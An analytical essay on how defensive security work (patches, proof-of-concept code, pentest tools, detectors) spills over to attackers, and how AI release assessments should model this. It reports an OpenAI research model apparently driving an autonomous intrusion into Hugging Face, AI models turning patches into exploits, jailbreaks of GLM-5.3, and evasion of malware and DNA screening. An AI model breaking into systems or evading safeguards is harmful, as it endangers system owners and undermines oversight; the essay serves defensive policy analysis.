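# How defensive AI work can help attackers, and how to model it when deciding whether to release a model

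## What a defensive spillover is, and why release assessments leave it out

Defensive spillover is the benefit attackers get from the knowledge, fixes and tools that defenders produce. For example, when a software company learns of a flaw in its program, it publishes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong, a technique called patch diffing. An attacker who does this can write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the system should not allow, and use it against computers that have not installed the update.

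That reading used to take time and expertise. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a case in which software did all of it, which Riley (2026) summarises in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Attackers had built a framework called exploit_agent, connected it to several large language models and set it to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When the framework found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without human involvement. The framework was on an exposed server, next to data taken from victims. The vendors were doing what their customers want when they released those patches.

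The same effect matters when deciding who should get a powerful AI model. Some models are now very good at finding software flaws, and a common argument for sharing them is that defenders will find and fix more. Each fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can also read it to learn about the flaw. Formal comparisons of release policies can leave this out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a detailed comparison that treats attackers and defenders separately, but it doesn't include what attackers learn from the defence.

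### What counts, and what only looks similar

Besides patches, attackers can use proof-of-concept code, which security researchers publish to show that a flaw is real and to let defenders test their own systems. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of the vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours. The fastest case took 35 minutes. Some of those attacks would have happened anyway, so 91% overstates the share that the published code caused. Attackers sometimes need much less than code. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a writer whose AI agents could find an exploit before the patch was public, working only from a rough idea of the problem.

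Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) described an earlier version of this idea, which they called transferability, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse it or people trying to stop them. For example, someone who knows how a detection system is designed can sometimes build an attack that avoids it. They added that how well knowledge transfers varies from case to case. A release decision involves a longer chain than publication does. Defensive spillover is transferability at the end of that chain, after a developer has given defenders a model and attackers learn from the fixes, detectors and write-ups the defenders produce with it.

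A defensive spillover is easy to confuse with *direct dual use*, in which an attacker uses the released model itself. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) describe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* how the same pattern-recognition methods can spot anomalies on a network or help an attack evade detection. A rough test for telling the two apart is to ask what would change if the attacker had never used the model. If a criminal downloads a model and uses it to search a hospital's software for flaws, that attack would stop without the model. But if the hospital's supplier uses the model to find and patch a flaw, and the criminal learns of the flaw by reading the patch, keeping the model from the criminal would make no difference.

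A real case can involve both spillover and direct dual use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users of its Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 of computing each, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on set-up and testing. The information in the fixes was spillover, while the model's ability to build attacks was direct dual use. The attacks on the most recent versions combined the two, using one flaw revealed by a published fix and a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's remaining protections. An assessor who files the whole result under "misuse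 of an open model" will overlook that Mozilla could keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, a remedy that doesn't involve the model.

In a *reverse spillover*, defenders learn from attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main driver. Commey recounts that the response team ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, extracted traces of the intrusion and worked out which credentials it had affected. Knowledge that helps attackers is not always so useful to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out, for example, that a centrifuge blueprint does not help someone build a better bunker.

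The hardest case to distinguish from a defensive spillover is safety research that makes models more capable in general. For example, a training method that makes models follow instructions reliably makes them safer in one respect, but also more useful to anyone with a job to do, including criminals. Attackers benefit from this protective work, as they do in a spillover, but they learn nothing about any defence. They benefit because the model is better, so an assessment should count the gain as part of the model's abilities. Counting it as a spillover too would count it twice. A paper that explains a way around a model's safeguards does create a spillover, because its readers learn where a particular defence is weak.

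### Two kinds of attacker

Commey divides attackers by what they could do if the developer withheld the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, could still get a substitute with comparable capability. They may steal the model's weights (its learned parameters), train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic adversaries mostly lack these options, and their numbers grow as public access gets cheaper and easier.

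The defenders are scattered. They include volunteers who maintain open-source software, company security teams, and small organisations that use whatever defences they can afford. Many of them can't easily get a substitute for a withheld model. Commey's central worry is therefore that withholding a model can delay defenders for longer than it delays the sophisticated attackers who were the reason for withholding it.

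The division also matters for spillovers, though the dividing line is slightly different. A well-staffed attacker may already know what a patch would reveal, or be able to find out without help, but a published exploit can give an opportunist most of what they need for an attack. The operator of exploit_agent fits neither description well, because they were able to automate the whole sequence but carelessly left it on an exposed server.

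### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies, which are the options under comparison from here on.

Under *controlled access*, the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it and for what. The developer can watch for abuse and cut off users. These controls can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion into its systems with commercial models, but they refused the material because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

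A *defender-first window* gives selected defenders the model for a period before everyone else gets it. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In Commey's version, the developer chooses when the window closes and the model becomes public. Glasswing's head start instead ended within five months, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that is similarly good at building exploits.

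Under *open weights with safeguards*, the developer trains the model to refuse some harmful requests before releasing the parameters, which anyone can then download and nobody can recall. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove these refusals. The refusals still deter some casual misuse, but they also make legitimate work somewhat harder.

*Open weights with few restrictions* remove most of that friction for everyone. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in this category. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch's researchers had a similar experience. They presented their Firefox attacks as a security exercise and got no refusals from any provider. GLM-5.3 does have some safeguards, so the two open policies differ in degree.

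### The missing entry

Commey models harm as increasing with the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders can do. The gap widens when sophisticated attackers obtain the AI model or a substitute. It narrows when defenders obtain one, and narrows further when many defenders take part, because extra maintainers cover software that additional copies of one defensive workflow would not reach. In Commey's model, nothing defenders do with the AI model widens the gap. The paper lists this among its limitations, stating that "defensive spillovers to attackers are not modeled." Elsewhere in the paper, "defensive spillovers" refers to the benefits that broad participation brings to other defenders, which Commey does model.

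Under this accounting, an analyst assessing Glasswing would count the vulnerabilities that defenders found and fixed as protection. But once the fixes are public, attackers can use them to work out where to look on every machine that has not yet installed them. Ament and colleagues raise this concern about Glasswing and about Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. Many of the fixes may never lead to an exploit, but some will, and the analyst has not subtracted the resulting harm. The programme's benefit is therefore smaller than the analyst's figure. Fixing flaws is still not a mistake, because a flaw that nobody fixes stays open to whoever finds it next.

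The gap has partly historical causes. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people debating AI publication borrowed their assumptions from the disclosure of software flaws. OpenAI borrowed the vocabulary too, calling its staged release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". For ordinary software, the assumptions are often sound. A vendor can usually write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. What attackers learn from the patch then soon stops being useful, so leaving it out of an assessment makes little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this carried over to AI, where the weakness may be a social habit that no update can remove, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Exploit_agent and the Firefox experiment now cast some doubt on the assumptions for software as well, because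 both exploit the period before users are protected.

Release assessments also leave out spillovers partly to keep the mathematics simple. In Commey's model, attackers and defenders acquire capability separately, without forming coalitions, competing for scarce inputs or learning from each other's acquisition. A spillover links the two groups, so such a model leaves it out unless the modeller deliberately adds it.

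Assessments can also miss spillovers because assessors focus on the AI system itself. Corsi and colleagues sort the factors that tilt AI towards attack or defence into six groups, including the system's raw capability, who can access it, how easily people can modify it and how it spreads. These factors are sensible for assessing an AI system, but a patch that a maintainer wrote with the system's help is ordinary software and doesn't clearly fit any of the six groups.

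Commey names six unmeasured quantities that the model needs. The attackers' gain from defensive work is not among them, because the model has no term for it. Commey does include "attacker spillovers" in the evidence that a real release decision would require, alongside the time it takes to produce a tested patch and the rate at which users install it. But measuring these spillovers could not yet change the model's ranking.

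The existing model of release decisions needs a separate entry for defensive spillovers. Entering a lower figure for the protection defenders produce, net of what attackers learn from it, would be enough only if attackers gained the same fraction of every defensive effort, at the same time as defenders, under every release policy. But attackers can start work when a fix becomes public, while users are protected only once they install it. The fraction attackers gain is also likely to depend on the policy. During a defender-first window, most people who read the fixes with bad intentions don't have the AI model. After an open release, they can use it to read the fixes, as Epoch did with Firefox.

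Leaving out spillover can make both open release and a defender-first window look better than they should, so the omission does not clearly favor either policy. Commey's model gives open release the most credit for defensive work, so open release probably also has the most spillover missing from its assessment. A defender-first window gets less credit, but it is meant to keep attackers behind for a while, and every fix that defenders publish during the window reduces defenders' lead.

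## Security fixes that show attackers where the flaw was

A flaw is a *zero-day* while the software's maintainers do not yet know about it. Once they publish a fix, it becomes an *N-day*, a flaw that is public or patched but still present on some systems. Attackers who learn from a patch target those systems. This takes several steps, and the patch helps with some of them much more than others.

### From the fix to the attack

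Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers, usually in private, and a maintainer then changes the code to remove it. The change can be very small. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to a JavaScript package called dirty-json that replaced one line and was titled "(probably) fixed REDOS issues". ReDoS is a type of flaw that lets someone freeze a program by sending it specially constructed text. An attacker could learn the type of flaw from the fix's title and its location from the changed line.

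Open-source projects then usually publish the corrected source code, often before they have built a new version for users to install. Companies that keep their source code private, as Microsoft does with Windows, publish only the finished program, or binary. A binary is harder to read because it lacks the names and structure that programmers rely on, but specialised tools can partly reconstruct them.

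Patch diffing now gives an attacker an unexplained list of changes, many of which may have nothing to do with security. The attacker has to work out which change removed a flaw and what that flaw let an outsider do. Release notes and public research often help, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that N-days come with both, as well as the code.

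Next the attacker tries to trigger the flaw by finding an input that makes the old version misbehave but not the new one. Success often causes a crash, which shows that the attacker has found the right flaw and can reach it but doesn't give them control of anything. To build an exploit, they have to turn the crash into something useful, such as running their own instructions, and get past the protections that modern systems have against this. Then they have to find computers running the old version, deliver the exploit and avoid being noticed.

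The patch helps the attacker most in the middle of this sequence, when they are looking for the flaw and trying to reach it. It reveals much less about how to defeat the system's other protections, and nothing about who hasn't updated.

### The patch gap

How much the attacker can gain depends on the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. For open-source software, the gap consists of the time until a release includes the fix and the time until that release is installed. During the first part, even a careful user can't install the fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release for a set of fixes to the Firefox browser.

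The second part runs from release to installation. Under Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organisations, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled computers, and a forced restart follows only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues regard this as fairly quick. Industrial control systems and medical devices often take far longer to update, because their operators can stop them only at fixed times or have to wait for the manufacturer.

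Slow updating gives attackers more time to use the same exploit. Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from a patch. An office computer that updates on day 10 is safe from that exploit, while a hospital scanner that updates on day 90 is exposed for 60 days. If attackers need only one day, the office computer is exposed for 9 days and the scanner for 89, so updating on day 10 is no longer soon enough to keep the office computer safe.

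Users may also not know that an update matters. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose fixes they could retrieve from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, a developer had written the fix before the entry appeared. The median gap was 18 days, but a minority of very long gaps raised the mean to 147. Developers can write a fix before making it public, so attackers may have had less time than these figures suggest. Still, an attacker who watches code repositories can often learn of a flaw before an administrator who waits for the CVE entry.

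Anil Madhavapeddy, the writer Schneier quoted on how little information an AI agent needs, maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. In a case he described from August 2026, he pointed an agent at the relevant part of the code, and it built a working exploit in under a minute (Cornelißen, 2026, *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*). He then posted his fix publicly so that others could check it. About ten minutes later, his web server received requests that tried the kind of trick the fix was meant to block. Automated scanners try such tricks on web servers all the time, so the timing doesn't prove that anyone had read the fix. But the fix was public for two weeks before the matter was closed, which was more than enough time for someone to read it.

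### How long this used to take

In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed that software can sometimes generate a working exploit from just a program and its patched version (cited in David and Gervais, 2026, *Patch2Vuln*). For most flaws, though, patch diffing remained slow work for specialists. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. They also cite Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw for which a public exploit took about two weeks to appear.

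The best-known N-day attack is WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. It shows how much damage an attack can do when many systems have not been updated. But its makers did not need to derive an exploit from the patch, because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a working one in April. Only part of the harm from N-days is therefore defensive spillover, since some attacks owe little to the fix.

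### Anthropic's experiment

In a study published on June 8, 2026, Xiao and colleagues examined how far language models could get in turning a patch into an exploit without human help. They tested several Anthropic models, with safeguards turned off, on flaws in Firefox and Windows. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, and the others were models Anthropic had released to the public.

For Firefox, the researchers chose 18 fixes to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. They gave each model the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix, but no internet access. They withheld the original bug report and the test that Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix, since either could have shown how to trigger the flaw.

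The first task was to produce a crash in the old version that did not occur in the new one. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. Its first success took about 12 minutes, and 13 came within 40 minutes. It was also more reliable than the public models. When the researchers gave the three best models 50 attempts at every flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash on all 50 attempts for seven flaws, while each of the other two did so for only one.

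The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach. The exploit also had to fail on the patched version. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them within roughly 12 hours, counting its fastest successful attempt for each flaw. Mozilla had published the fix for the first exploit's flaw 18 days before it released the corrected Firefox. The researchers ran the test months later, on fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, but an attacker who used the same model as soon as that fix appeared could have had an exploit more than two weeks before any ordinary user could update.

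The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The models received the old and new binaries, the output of standard tools for comparing and reading them, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. They could test their exploits on a vulnerable machine. An exploit counted if it gave a user with few permissions full control of the system.

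Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws for about $2,200 in total, and built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The table compares it with Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

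The public models were much closer to Mythos Preview at producing crashes than at producing exploits. Among the older public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit, and no public model completed a Windows exploit. This fits the fact that a patch reveals where the flaw was. Several models could use the patch to find and reach the flaw, but taking control of the system from there depended much more on the model's own ability.

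The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's exploitability ratings, which help administrators decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft set these ratings with human researchers in mind.

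### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers behind the Firefox result tested the JavaScript engine on its own, which made the results easier to check. The full browser has further protections, so the result doesn't measure how easily someone could attack a Firefox user. Ament and colleagues encountered these protections in their experiment with GLM 5.3. In one attempt, the model used a published fix to gain read and write access to the browser's memory, but it still needed further stages to read its target file. Its fastest successful attempt took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after Ament and colleagues had spent about $100,000 on computing, though they caution that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded.

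The Windows exploits are limited in a different way, because all 21 flaws only allow someone who can already run programs on a computer to gain more control over it. Xiao and colleagues chose this type because they could automatically check whether an exploit worked. A real attacker would first need another way in, such as a stolen password. They would also need to find targets and avoid detection, which takes time and money that the $2,000 does not cover.

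Turning the safeguards off was reasonable for measuring what the models can do, but it makes the results less informative about what a customer could get from them. The safeguards on a hosted model may stop or slow some attackers, but not those who use a downloadable model of similar ability instead.

The study's most important omission for measuring spillover is a comparison without the patch. Every model had the fix, so the eight exploits show that a patch and a strong model are enough together, but not how many of the same flaws a model would have found and exploited without the patch. The benchmark CyberBinGym does compare models with and without the patch.

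AI companies have released stronger models since June, so the same tests would probably produce more exploits today.

### Patches that cost cents to read, and patches that are hard to use

Some patches are much cheaper to exploit than the ones in Anthropic's study. Tran and colleagues built PoCEvolve, a system that tries to produce a proof of concept from a fix. A language model first reads the change and writes a vulnerability report, since none has been published yet. The system then generates attempts and tests them. If they keep failing, the model reviews what went wrong and rewrites its instructions for the next round.

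The researchers tested it on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages. The average cost per flaw, including failures, ranged from $0.03 to $0.25 depending on the set-up. The cheapest set-up succeeded on 28.4% of the flaws. The best, which used a newer model, Qwen3.7-Plus, succeeded on 85.3% at about $0.12 per flaw. Most of that success came from the model itself. When the researchers simply asked for a proof of concept, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 77.9% of the flaws and the older GPT-4o-mini on 19.5%.

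These costs are not directly comparable with the $2,000 for a Windows exploit, because PoCEvolve only has to trigger a flaw, and the JavaScript packages have few of the defences that protect an operating system's kernel. The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it is smaller for some types of flaw. For example, if a flaw lets an outsider run commands on a server, a program that triggers it is already close to an attack.

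The success rate may also overstate how well the system would do on new patches. The examples that Tran and colleagues discuss date from 2018 to 2021, so the models could have seen exploits for some of them in training. The researchers reply that a model relying on memory would have done equally well without their system. That supports their claim that the system helps, but memory could still have raised all the scores. Their purpose was defensive. About 70% of the fixes they examined in the CVE list came without a test that administrators could use to check their own systems.

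David and Gervais obtained much weaker results with patches for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Their system, Patch2Vuln, gave a language model the old and new binaries of 20 security updates, but no source code, public notice or web access. The model found the function that contained the security fix in 10 of the 20 cases, but it never produced a crash. It correctly reported no vulnerability in five comparison cases that contained no security fix.

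In six of the ten failures, the tools that compared the two binaries left the relevant function out of the list they gave the model, so the model could not identify it. One update to the network program tcpdump changed 496 functions, and the tools selected none of the relevant ones. Linux distributions often combine several fixes with ordinary maintenance in one update, which makes each fix harder to find.

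Finding the right function was not always enough either. For Expat, a library that reads XML files, the model correctly identified the changed code and the type of flaw, but none of the 41 inputs the researchers tested made the old version behave differently from the new one. Many updates of this kind add limits that matter only for extremely large inputs, or checks against problems that may be impossible to reach in practice. In such cases, a patch can accurately reveal a flaw without helping an attacker much.

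The absence of crashes should not be too reassuring, because David and Gervais told the model not to produce exploits and limited it to a set of safe local tests. The model also lacked information that a real attacker would usually have. In Anthropic's Windows test, by contrast, the models had Microsoft's notices and could keep trying on a live machine. Together, the studies suggest that how much a patch helps an attacker varies greatly with the type of flaw and the surrounding protections. A single figure for all patches would be too high for many Linux updates and far too low for some web software.

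### How soon real attacks follow

Incident records add to the laboratory results on patches by giving some idea of what attackers actually do. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual report, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It reports that in 32% of intrusions, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, the most common route. It estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days, meaning that attackers began on average a week before the patch came out. The average had been 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

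The average in these figures includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers learn from patches. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three others 14 days after it. The average is minus seven days, even though attackers take two weeks to exploit a patched flaw. If they started exploiting patched flaws ten days sooner, the average would fall by only three days. A higher share of zero-days could lower it much further without any change in how attackers use patches.

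Zero-days make up a large share of exploited flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that Mandiant tracked 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited, 97 of them before a patch was available and 41 only afterwards. According to CPO Magazine, attackers exploited 12% of those 41 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages come much closer to measuring how quickly attackers exploit flaws that patches reveal, but they are from before models could do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit.

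Attackers can exploit the same flaw both before and after it is patched. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the company patched it in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so afterwards. The earlier groups could not have learned from the patch. The later three may have, but they could also have copied the earlier attacks.

Attackers leave many flaws alone even when public code shows how to exploit them. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* quotes Mandiant's finding that 72% of the 2023 flaws with a public proof of concept or exploit had no known use in real attacks. This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's figure of 91% exploited within 48 hours. The two companies may have counted different sets of flaws, and attacks may have become more automated since 2023.

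More recent figures do show less time between disclosure and exploitation. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long newly published flaws took to enter the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. This measure is also flawed, because a flaw enters the catalogue some time after the first attack and the catalogue includes zero-days.

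Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of the company's annual report. Verizon says attackers' use of AI has cut the time defenders have from months to hours. Kutscher is more cautious and does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Both draw on data from 2025, before Mythos Preview and GLM 5.3, so neither can show how much those models have changed things since.

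Defenders, meanwhile, have been getting slower at patching. CPO Magazine reports from the Verizon data that the median time to install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organisations patched only 26% of the critical flaws in the government catalogue. They also had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before. Programmes such as Project Glasswing are likely to increase that number. If organisations can't speed up their patching to match, they will take longer to install each fix, and attackers will have more time to exploit the flaw it reveals.

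## Defensive tools and detectors that attackers can run themselves

An attacker who has learned of a flaw from a patch still has to find computers without the update, break into them and work from there towards something valuable. Defenders have written software that does much of this to test their own systems, and attackers can run it too. Attackers can also run defenders' detectors to find out in advance which attempts will get through.

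### Testing tools in criminal hands

In penetration testing, a security team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points before criminals do. A testing tool looks for exposed machines, tries known flaws and weak passwords, and records what worked. Criminals follow the same steps, and the software can't reliably check whether the owner has agreed. CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI testing tool, carried a warning to use it only on systems the user owns or has permission to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the warning did little to stop attackers.

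Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that security teams use to simulate attacks, is an older example. Criminals stole old versions and made unlicensed copies, which Europol connected to the Ryuk and Conti ransomware, according to Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*. Britain's National Crime Agency said the tool let criminals deploy ransomware "at speed and at scale", as Computing's *Cobalt Strike servers disrupted in major cybercrime operation* reports. After an investigation that began in 2021, police gave service providers in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses, and 593 were offline by the end of the week, according to *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* by Fortra, the tool's maker. However, shutting down a server doesn't delete the criminal's copy of the software.

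Cobalt Strike still needed a person to direct the attack. The AI tools that attackers adopted in 2025 and 2026 leave many of the decisions to a language model. The operator names a target and a goal, and the software plans an attack, looks for flaws, tests ways to break in and tries another approach when one fails.

Most of the early evidence about these tools came from criminals. HexStrike-AI, a framework from 2025, directs more than 150 specialised AI agents. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) found attackers discussing it on the dark web within hours of its release. Some claimed it had cut the time to exploit a flaw from days to under 10 minutes. According to The Hacker News (2025), forum users said they had used it on three flaws that Citrix had disclosed a week earlier, and some offered apparently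 vulnerable systems for sale. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, so these posts are weak evidence about speed.

Better evidence of actual use came a year later. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists HexStrike among the tools the agency has seen attackers use. By then, CISA had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

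In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, saying it was for authorised testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In South Korea, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Many of those attempts may have failed, but even failed attempts take up defenders' time. An analyst at Google told Sabin that some incident response firms were turning cases away because they lacked the resources.

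A campaign that used Cairn, another open-source tool, gives a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes 25 operations that Palo Alto Networks traced to August and September 2026. The attackers targeted at least 19 organisations and got access or data at 10. The company's researchers believe that one person or a small team ran the campaign. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, so ARTEX's three hours doesn't show how long a typical attack takes. The software also had human help; for one target, someone had already collected network addresses and shared passwords.

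Cost does little to limit such campaigns. The Japanese trade report *広がるオープンソースAI攻撃ツール 1社あたり数十ドルの費用で高速攻撃* (クラウド Watch, 2026) puts the AI fees at tens of dollars per targeted company.

CISA and Palo Alto Networks agree that these tools haven't given attackers new techniques. The Cairn operators relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and old, publicly known flaws. The tools do some of the attackers' work, so attackers can handle more targets at once than their own working hours used to allow. Ordinary precautions therefore still work, but attackers are now more likely to have time to attack organisations that have neglected those precautions.

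AI tools that search code for flaws are even easier to use on other people's software. Anyone can download an open-source program and search it without touching the owner's computers. Someone who finds a real flaw this way and doesn't report it has a zero-day, a flaw the developers don't know about. Many people who search this way do report what they find. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, says that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed open-source projects. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing reports.

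ARTEX contains no model of its own, so attacks with it combine direct dual use and spillover, as the Firefox experiment did. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. Using DeepSeek was direct dual use, and using ARTEX was a defensive spillover. A security company with access to a restricted model could use that model to write and publish a better testing tool, which attackers could then run on another model.

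### How a detector helps the people it is meant to catch

If attackers can run a detector on their own material first, they can discard whatever it flags and use the rest. How much this helps them depends on how many times they can query the detector and how much they learn from each result.

Suppose each variant of an attack has an independent 2% chance of passing the detector. An attacker who can test *n* variants in private has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of finding at least one that passes, compared with 2% for an attacker who gets a single blind try.

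| Variants tested in private | Chance of finding one that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Private testing matters because it hides the failed attempts. If an attacker sent 100 variants to a real target, the chance that one got through would still be 87%, but the detector would flag about 98 of them, so the defender would have plenty of warning and could block the sender. If the attacker tests the variants privately first, the defender sees only the one that works.

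The formula assumes that each variant passes or fails independently, but variants often share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no variant can pass, and a 50% chance that each variant passes 4% of the time. A single try still succeeds 2% of the time, but an attacker who runs 100 private tests now finds a passing variant only 49% of the time. Repeated testing is therefore much less effective against a detector that recognises what all the variants have in common.

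A detector that gives a score can help an attacker more than one that gives only a yes or no, because the attacker can use the score to direct the search instead of guessing. Someone trying to open a four-digit padlock may have to try all 10,000 combinations if they learn only whether it opened. If the lock also showed how many digits were correct, they could work out one digit at a time and open it in at most 40 tries. Real detector scores are a less exact guide than this.

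Malware scanners are especially exposed to private testing. Companies sell them to the public, and an attacker who installs one on an isolated computer can test as many files as they like without the company seeing any of them. Variants are also easy to produce. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) reports that by 2018 up to 94% of the malicious programs that defenders discovered could change their own code while staying harmful. These changes are mainly a problem for scanners that look only for known code, and the figure doesn't show how many attackers test their programs first. An attacker who tests a program can't rely on the result for long, because the company may update the scanner before the attack.

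The detail that a synthetic media detector gives honest users can also help forgers. A newspaper editor who suspects that a video is fake would like a percentage and an explanation, since a bare "fake" is hard to check. A forger who uploads the video before publishing it gets the same explanation. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon described a campaign that used live deepfakes against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange that answers only pass or fail, and allows each customer a few attempts, gives a forger much less information than the editor's detector does.

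### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of research led by Microsoft, calls DNA synthesis a choke point because a protein designed on a computer can't be made without it. The project began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues were preparing for a workshop. They used AI to produce altered genetic sequences for the toxin ricin and sent them to four DNA companies. Almost all passed the screening. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who attended the workshop, advised them not to distribute their paper.

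The larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), found that thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins went undetected by screening software. The researchers and the screening companies developed an update to the software, and the trade site GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. It is unclear whether the proteins in the remaining 3% would work, because the researchers made none of the proteins and had only software predictions of how they would behave.

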